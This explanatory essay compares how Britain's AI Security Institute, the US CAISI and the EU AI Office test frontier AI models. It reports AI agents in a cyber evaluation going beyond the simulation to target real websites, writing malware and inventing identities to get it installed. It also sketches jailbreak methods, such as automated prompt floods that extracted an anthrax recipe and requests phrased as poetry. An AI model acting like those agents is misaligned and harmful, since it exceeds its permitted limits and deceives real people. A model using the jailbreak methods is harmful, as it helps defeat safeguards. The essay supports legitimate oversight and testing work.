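# How to design a public body that tests AI systems: credibility, speed and funding

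## What public AI testing bodies do

A public AI testing body is a standing government organisation that tests AI systems it did not build and reports what it finds. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States runs one inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European Union's is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also enforces the EU's AI Act. Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and France have set up bodies too. The British, American and European bodies concentrate on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies (the developers) build these models.

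Governments want public testing bodies because they have to make decisions about AI systems they know little about. Suppose a developer tells a ministry that its next model, due out in ten days, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials must decide whether to warn the banks, patch government networks first, or ask the developer to wait. The developer has worked with the model for months and holds the training records and its own test results, but it also has a product to sell. The ministry has only the access the developer grants. A presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told US agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Developers would let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

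More time would help less than one might expect, because nobody can calculate in advance what a large model will do. An engineer can work out from drawings roughly what load a bridge will carry, but a model's abilities emerge from training on vast amounts of data, and no engineer writes them in one by one. The OECD's 2024 article *AI Safety Institutes* says that testers cannot easily predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or where its abilities stop, and that a user may extend those abilities after the test by connecting the model to new tools. Tests and safeguards that work on this year's models may fail on next year's. The body therefore has to learn what a model can do by testing it, and report useful findings from a limited number of tests.

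### The basic terms

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do, with a rule for scoring the result. A small example is DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US testing body. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it contains 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same procedure might yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got half the dual-use questions right, and the best scored about 67%. The models often answered questions even when they had identified the danger in them.

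A test's scoring rule matters as much as its questions. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report from November 2026, researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of booking a flight with an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which testers will miss if they don't look at the steps.

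To act on evaluations of an AI system, an official needs a verdict, which is a stated conclusion about a named version of the system under named conditions. A score such as 67% is not enough. An invented example of a verdict is: "Version 2 of this model, with its public safeguards switched on, gives a chemistry student no more help towards a nerve agent than a web search does." This verdict would not apply to version 3, or to version 2 without its safeguards. Specialists call this kind of help "uplift", meaning the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

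Before testers can report what a model can do, they have to be fairly sure they have seen its full ability. Elicitation means getting a model to show that ability through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. A model that fails a synthesis question on the first try may answer it on the tenth, or on the first if the tester connects it to a chemistry database. Testers who stop early will underestimate what a patient criminal could get the model to do.

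Pre-release access is a developer's permission to test a system before the public or customers can use it. The US body's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provide for this access. Black-box access covers only a system's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings, training records or logs, so testers send in questions and read the replies, much as a paying customer would. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure for the AI Office's tests, lists much deeper access, covering source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the means to inspect and alter the system while it runs.

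### Five jobs

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to the Associated Press. People who call for "a body to oversee AI" often have a single agency like this in mind. In AI, the work is split into at least five jobs, which are handled by different bodies or by nobody.

Measuring means running evaluations and reporting the results. By its own account, the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, tests leading systems before and after release, and studies whether models can help with cyberattacks, how well their safeguards hold, and whether they might evade attempts to control them. The US body covers a narrower range of dangers but a wider range of systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out the body's mandate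 under its newest name, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign adversaries' systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. The body has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It needed no permission because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

Setting standards means defining how people should test and what counts as good practice. In 2024, developers ran their own evaluations without any common approach to quality, according to the OECD article. NIST has long written standards for other industries, and its AI centre drafts guidelines and helps companies towards voluntary standards. The AI Office draws up codes of practice with developers and outside experts. AISI contributes more practically by giving away its testing software, Inspect, for other researchers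 to build on.

Neither job settles whether a risk is acceptable. A measurement may show that a model makes a certain attack twice as easy. Whether the country should accept that in exchange for the model's benefits is a question of values, and someone has to be accountable for the decision. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments and companies promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* called this an open technical problem at the time. In Britain, AISI informs ministers and supports developers' own safety decisions, but ministers and developers make the decisions. The US order of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified cyber tests. This is the nearest American equivalent of a ruling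 on risk, but it only judges what a model can do. NIST's director has a say in designing the process but is not among the officials the order names for the determination itself.

The three bodies differ most in their power to compel developers to act. The AI Office alone can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and it can evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions. Enforcement only began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AISI and its US counterpart work by agreement, and the June order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

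Governments have done least about the fifth job, supervising other evaluators, which means deciding who is fit to test AI systems and checking their work. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that leading US developers signed voluntary commitments in September 2026 that include independent external audits. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will monitor these commitments, and the developers can limit an outside evaluator's access or skip the evaluation. The AI Office has a small part in supervising evaluators. When the Commission appoints outside experts to test a model on its behalf, it must look at shared ownership and staff, and at contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement applies only to experts the Commission appoints, not to evaluators in general.

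The mandates are grouped by job below. CAISI is the US body, which had that name from 2025 until the autumn of 2026.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent department | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | US Department of Commerce, through NIST | European Commission, in its digital directorate (DG Connect) |
| Measuring | Yes, before and after release | Yes, unclassified tests | Yes, itself or through appointed experts |
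| Setting standards | Shares methods and software | Guidelines and voluntary standards | Codes of practice and guidelines |
| Judging acceptable risk | No; informs ministers and developers | No; the NSA's director designates covered models | Yes, within the AI Act |
| Enforcing | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Supervising other evaluators | No | No; may sign agreements with them | Only the experts whom the Commission appoints |
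| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can require access and corrective measures, and fine |

Two of the three bodies also have a task that may conflict with their other work. CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists promoting AI across the European economy among the Office's duties, along with investigating developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, warned in 2024 that bodies with such a wide scope would have to balance safety against adoption. AISI has the narrower stated purpose of understanding the risks and possible remedies and telling governments about them.

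### From proposals to institutes

Proposals for public oversight of AI systems predate the institutes. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the American lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, with the power to keep some algorithms off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, proposed more modestly that governments build the capacity to continually measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, so that they could base policy on their own knowledge. Britain later built something close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed. The EU adopted part of Tutt's proposal, a regulator that can impose sanctions, but the AI Act does not require general-purpose models to get official approval before they go on sale.

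Britain started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The Biden administration announced its own institute, inside NIST, in the same week as the summit. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) dates the European Commission's decision creating the AI Office to 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act entered into force. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to form an international network. Some built on existing institutions. Singapore used a Digital Trust Centre that it had opened in 2022, and France drew on its national computer science institute and its metrology laboratory.

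The US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and NIST also records a joint pre-release test by the American and British institutes. The AI Office was slower to start. The Centre for Future Generations pointed out that more than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no chief scientist and no head of its safety unit, while the British institute had published a progress report after 81 days. The think tank concluded that the Office was not really an AI safety institute, because the Commission had designed it to apply a law and only later gave it a safety institute's duties. The staffing complaint is now out of date, since the Office has more than 125 employees, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and the support of a panel of 60 independent experts. Hiring does not resolve the harder question of whether the people who enforce a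 law are also the right people to do open-ended research.

In early 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. The OECD's database links the change to a wider mandate covering offensive and hostile uses of AI. However, the institute still lists alignment, or whether systems behave as their makers intend, among its research areas. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre continued testing, but it renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

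The American centre was renamed again after a September 2026 order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar notes that the order changed no definitions at first, so the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. Other changes at the centre matter more than its name to anyone who relies on its findings. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

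Governments now have three designs to choose from. One is an institute without legal powers, such as AISI, which depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. Another is a regulator that can require tests, such as the AI Office. In the newest proposal, a public authority would license and supervise private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, which would do the testing. Advocates of these designs disagree about what a test can establish when nobody has a theory of how the systems work, what makes a verdict credible to people who did not run the test, how quickly a credible verdict can be reached, who should pay for it, and who should govern the body and control what it publishes.

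## The case for a government institute without legal powers

AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, delay a release or repair a flaw. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended this arrangement in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). He described AI as closer to the internet than to a medicine. Because it is a general-purpose technology, he wants existing regulators to police its uses after release, under laws such as those on equality, data protection and online safety. AISI examines the most advanced models closely before release. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

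Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked him which regulators could block an AI system if they found a serious risk in advance. The main example he thought of was a law on automated decision-making, which restricts a particular use of AI rather than the release of a model. The government is therefore relying heavily on a body that can only advise, and the first argument for doing so is candour.

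A developer that shows a weakness to an inspector with the power to fine it gives that inspector evidence against itself. It has less to lose by showing the same weakness to a body that can only help. Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, which plays the attacker, told The New York Times in May 2026 that after his team reports a flaw, the developers "try to fix it, report something back to us". Developers may also cooperate because they get skilled testing at public expense and can tell customers that a government has examined the product. But they do not share everything. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true, since a developer can explain its safeguards without opening its training records, but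 those records could help a tester know where to look.

An institute without powers also needs no statute, so a government can open one quickly. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he announced the institute that November. Legislation has been much slower. In March 2025 a minister said that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That October, when a peer asked about giving AISI binding functions, another minister replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In November 2026, when AISI had been testing companies' models for three years, Cavanaugh and Camilleri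 wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still had no power to compel companies to share them.

The other two arguments are about recruitment and secrecy. AISI describes itself as "like a startup in the government", able to recruit specialists a ministry would not normally attract. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because they require very sensitive knowledge. For example, if a chatbot describes a way to make a nerve agent, someone has to judge whether it would work, and the people best able to do so may be bound by official secrecy.

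A regulator could also hire specialists and consult the security services, so neither is a reason to leave AISI without powers. Sunak justified the institute by telling The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but that is a reason for any outside examiner, including one with legal powers. The case for an institute without powers depends on candour and an early start, and the early start matters less with each year the institute exists.

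### Staff, agreements and security links

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer for it in Parliament. Its director, the investor Henry de Zoete, led the effort to set up the institute while he was the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is also a technology investor and was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining AISI, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

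AISI's staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he moved partly because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He saw "immense value in lifting risks and uncertainties into the open" so that governments could make informed decisions, and he thought market pressure made it hard for well-meaning people inside the companies to do this.

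People on a tour of duty also leave. After about two years, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was returning to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until September 2026. She then stepped back for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has had three directors since its first anniversary. A regulator keeps its powers when its staff change, but a body whose standing comes from expertise has to keep replacing the experts who leave.

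AISI's access to models comes from voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers were slow to honour their first promises. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June 2024 on pledges made in 2023, but that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given AISI any model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in spring 2024 that pre-release testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Access has since become more regular. In September 2026 a government spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release.

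The links with the security services grew when the institute changed its name in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that AISI would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study criminal uses of AI, such as making child sexual abuse images. The release also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Adam Beaumont, who was director before de Zoete, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

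### A pre-release test from start to finish

Published accounts of several AISI tests show that a test usually begins when a developer chooses to share a model and sets the terms on which AISI can use it. AISI's testers then either leave the safeguards on and attack them, to learn how well they hold, or remove them, to learn what the model could do at full strength. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in one round of cyber tests in the summer of 2026, AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests for help with hacking. The results show what the models are capable of, but eWeek cautions that they are less informative about what an ordinary customer would encounter.

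Many of the cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve something hidden there. Models sometimes act outside the simulation. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that during what it called a routine evaluation, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Eastern Eye reported that 10 of the 122 systems under test had targeted real websites. One of them wrote malicious software and invented identities to persuade software owners to install it. Nobody found any resulting harm. AISI admitted that it should not have given the models unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It suspended further tests of Anthropic's Mythos model and reported the episode to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection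 law.

The New York Times gives the best description of a safeguards test, in which four AISI experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. Eventually the chatbot gave them a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe for making the mixture at home. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. The time such an attack takes is also a useful result, because it indicates how persistent a criminal would have to be. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

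The testers share their findings with the developer, whose engineers try to fix the weakness and report back. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the general pattern in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) as testing, then fixes, then more testing, before the developer decides whether to release the model. The repeat test matters because a fix may block one phrasing of a dangerous request and miss another. AISI has no formal part in the release decision, so the developer can release the model even if time runs out before the repeat test.

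AISI publishes its findings last, and often publishes little or nothing. In April 2026 it released its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which was being kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access, and security experts cited its findings widely. Much of its other research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted two detailed evaluations of named models by January 2026, one on OpenAI's o1 and one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of a successful attack would help others repeat it. But the secrecy also means that people outside government and the companies have to take most of AISI's record on trust.

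### What AISI has found, and who has checked it

Most of the figures come from AISI or from the ministry it belongs to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report for 2025–26, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of AISI's tests. The testers found some way around the safeguards of every system. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

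The most specific claim about repairs concerns OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European and American policy, says that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. She also says AISI has evaluated more than 30 models. She held a Google Public Policy Fellowship at CEPA, and Google is one of the developers whose models AISI tests. That is no reason to reject her claim about GPT-5, but the people who could confirm the repairs at first hand are AISI's testers and OpenAI's engineers. Developers also describe outside tests in system cards, the technical reports they publish alongside new models. These descriptions are good evidence that a test took place but weaker evidence of what it found, because the developer decides how much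 to include.

A minister who hears that AISI has tested a model and that flaws were "fixed before release" should therefore not conclude that the model is secure. If AISI's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they examined, developers have been selling systems with safeguards that a skilled attacker can defeat. The testing is still useful, because the institute gets particular vulnerabilities fixed and makes attacks slower and more expensive.

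The New York Times provides some outside support for the claim that determined testers can break safeguards. It describes the anthrax session and reports that Italian academics got bomb-related instructions out of a model by putting their requests into poetry. AISI has also worked on some assessments with its American counterpart, including one which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber abilities. A second government institute provides a useful check on AISI's findings, although it is a friendly partner.

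The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published the broadest outside assessment of AISI in July 2026. Granados Hernández quotes its praise for AISI's "world-leading work". MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the assessment's conclusion that AISI has built world-class technical capacity but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when harm comes to light. Its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to AISI, because it rates the testing highly and objects to what happens afterwards.

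### The American version

CAISI is the second large example of this design. It also relies on voluntary agreements, but its mandate is narrower than AISI's, and it sits in a standards agency, NIST, rather than a policy ministry. American officials disagree about whether CAISI should put testing or standards first.

At a congressional hearing in early 2026, White House science director Michael Kratsios said the most important thing for CAISI was "to focus on what NIST is really good at", MeriTalk reported. He argued that the standards CAISI and NIST publish will eventually spread AI across many industries. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, could use an agreed procedure for checking it, but would gain little from a secret test of a model's hacking ability. This work suits a body without legal powers, because writing standards requires no privileged access to unreleased models, and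 companies may adopt them because customers and insurers ask for it. Developers have also asked for more uniformity. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, while submitting their models to AISI, objected that the British and American institutes tested differently.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sees a larger role for testing. He told the same hearing that CAISI's evaluations were "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine or finance. He and Kratsios both want Congress to write the centre into law. Obernolte mainly wants continuity, because he thinks it is unhealthy for each new administration to set up a new agency. Such a law would make CAISI permanent and would not have to give it any power over developers.

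Putting standards first is difficult because somebody has to know which tests work before writing them into a standard. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. If she is right, a standard written now might lock in a poor method, and finding a better one requires more testing of the newest models. Kratsios's case is stronger for ordinary commercial uses, where products are more settled and many buyers have the same questions.

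### Influence without powers

No one has to give either institute a model or act on its findings. The risk to access was theoretical for most of AISI's history, but in the autumn of 2026 it lost access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. A House of Commons committee had warned in July that Britain could not necessarily count even on its allies for access to advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). Even when an institute has secure access, developers can ignore its findings. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote of an American plan for government vetting that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". The same could be said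 of AISI if a developer disagreed with one of its findings and released the model anyway.

Defenders of the design answer that people listen to an institute that knows its subject. The best evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee with a letter from AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI advised in the letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this conclusion highly uncertain. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham based his position on this advice. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement that would, among other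 things, allow independent experts to check how developers manage risks.

Foreign governments have paid attention too. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after its evaluation of Mythos, and The New York Times described the institute as a blueprint for others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to use this reputation to make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They propose that AISI help set requirements for private firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's existing accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. AISI could still do parts of that job if developers refused it access, although its testers would gradually fall behind if they never saw the newest models.

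All of this is influence over governments. Expertise has influenced developers when their interests coincided with the institute's, as when a flaw is embarrassing and cheap to fix. There is much less evidence about costly advice, such as a recommendation to delay a profitable model by three months. Even with the letter in hand, Burnham could only make requests. 10 Downing Street's release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says he has asked the companies to be transparent and is offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Irving saw as early as 2024 that more than requests might be needed. That year, TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving* described his work on what AISI should do if it found significant dangers. One option was to recommend how developers should deploy a model. The profile added that, if the government chose, AISI might one day become something closer to a regulator, able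 to make companies follow its recommendations.

CAISI shows that expertise alone does not bring influence. Obernolte says that the centre has had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, and developers have continued to sign agreements with it. But in the spring of 2026 industry sources told The New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" it, Hatheway reports. That June, a presidential order gave the director of the National Security Agency the decision about which models need special handling. AISI has more influence partly because it has more staff and money, but it also has more direct access to the people in charge. One of its leaders was for a time also the prime minister's adviser, and the present prime minister quotes its findings in public. CAISI works inside an agency of the Commerce Department, under a White House that would prefer it to write standards.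 Neither government is legally required to listen to its institute, so a change of prime minister could leave AISI in much the same position as CAISI.

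## The case for a regulator that can require tests

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can offer testers less time, less access or no model at all. A developer that expects its model to pass has little reason to do this, but one that is behind schedule or suspects that its new model is dangerous has much more. Advocates of a regulator conclude that voluntary cooperation is least reliable for the models that governments most need to test.

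In 2024, Computer Weekly reported, Britain's House of Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, although developers had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit. Access later improved, but in autumn 2026 AISI went 17 days without new American models, which showed that access can also depend on a foreign government.

Even a tester with full access cannot make anyone act on what it finds. Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, told MPs in the autumn of 2026 that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, and it does show that developers sometimes give up a release. But OpenAI set the standard and judged its own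 model against it, and no British authority could have overruled a decision to release the model. SCL, a British association for technology law, reports that the MPs heard evidence that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them. One company might therefore sell a model that another would shelve.

Compulsory rules could help a cautious developer, because it loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and conditions for slowing or stopping development. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such rules, because rich developers can afford expensive tests more easily than small ones. But OpenAI wants the rules to focus on the largest companies, which would reduce that advantage.

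A British regulator would have power only within Britain, however. It could bar a model from sale there, but it could not make a company in California hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep in the country. Its main leverage would be access to British customers, and the EU has more leverage of this kind because it has many more customers.

### What the EU can require

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) described the EU as the only jurisdiction at the time that could require evaluations of general-purpose models. The duty to test falls first on the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must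 evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders.

The AI Office checks this work and can start by asking for documents. Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the Office, demand the records the developer had to prepare and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the demand, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

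If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to test the model. The Office can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if the developer's paperwork is complete. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states. It can then demand access through the programming interface that customers use, or deeper access that includes source code. The Office's own staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

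The Office's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such a test. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its reasons. The alert puts a warning on record, but the Commission does not have to use its powers in response.

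Under Article 93, if test results raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the problem during talks with the Office, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can incur it by refusing access to a model or by breaking the Act's other rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine for refusing access could reach €600 million. If a developer refused AISI access, AISI could not impose a fine and could only repeat its request.

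The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The AI Office can therefore take a model off the market but has no general right to test it beforehand. AISI often gets access to models before release but cannot stop them from being released.

Most of the duties on developers began in August 2025, though models that were on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, testing models, ordering changes and imposing fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission has adopted its procedure for tests. By the end of November 2026 its enforcement powers were four months old, so the case for the European design still rested mainly on what the law permits. It was too early to know how a developer would respond to a compulsory test it disliked, or whether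 the results would survive a challenge in court.

The Office may also lack the skill to use its powers well. It can demand a model's weights, but it needs people who know how to test the model. Its staff have many other duties, so only some of them can work on tests. Outside experts can do some of the testing, if the Commission can find enough who have no recent ties to developers.

Even skilled testers would have trouble defending some of their methods before a judge. Paskov and colleagues cited research in which rewording the questions substantially changed a model's results, and a developer facing a large fine would surely raise this. They proposed a taskforce of vetted independent researchers, housed in one of the Act's existing expert bodies, to write standards and revise them as testing methods change. A regulator would therefore have to update its methods often and still treat developers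 consistently from one case to the next.

### What two parliamentary committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a British AI law on 14 September 2026. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing laws apply mainly once an AI system is in use, which leaves the responsibility with users rather than designers. No regulator can test a system before release or block it. The committee wants a single independent body, set up by statute, with the power to punish wrongdoing. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance, while low-risk systems would face lighter rules. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said a wait-and-see approach would leave the government noticing growing risks too late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası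 çağrısı*.

Existing regulators were less enthusiastic. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Computer Weekly reported that regulators would prefer a coordinating body to a single super-regulator. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that one body may not know enough about how hospitals or law firms use AI. That is a strong objection to a single regulator for every use of AI, but a weaker one to a regulator for a few very capable models, whose dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, are much the same whoever the customer is.

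The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed something closer to that narrower regulator in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. It made an economic case for regulation. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that small businesses would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted the safeguards. The table compares the ten weaknesses the committee found, as listed by SCL, with what the EU's AI Act provides for general-purpose models.

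| Weakness in British safeguards | Position under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Defines systemic risk, but sets no general limit on how much is acceptable |
| No legal power to access models | The Commission can demand access and fine a developer that refuses |
| No independent verification of developers' safety claims | The AI Office or appointed experts can test a model, but need not |
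| Too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment | Mostly outside the Act until the model goes on the market |
| No mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before high-risk systems go into use | Developers must assess models with systemic risk, without outside approval |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses | Developers must report serious incidents |
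| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No separate regime; the systemic-risk duties also cover open-weight models |
| Inadequate liability and routes to redress | Left to other laws |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches |

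The committee would go further than the EU at the development stage. Its regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, require independent checks of safety claims, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. A significant change to a model's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

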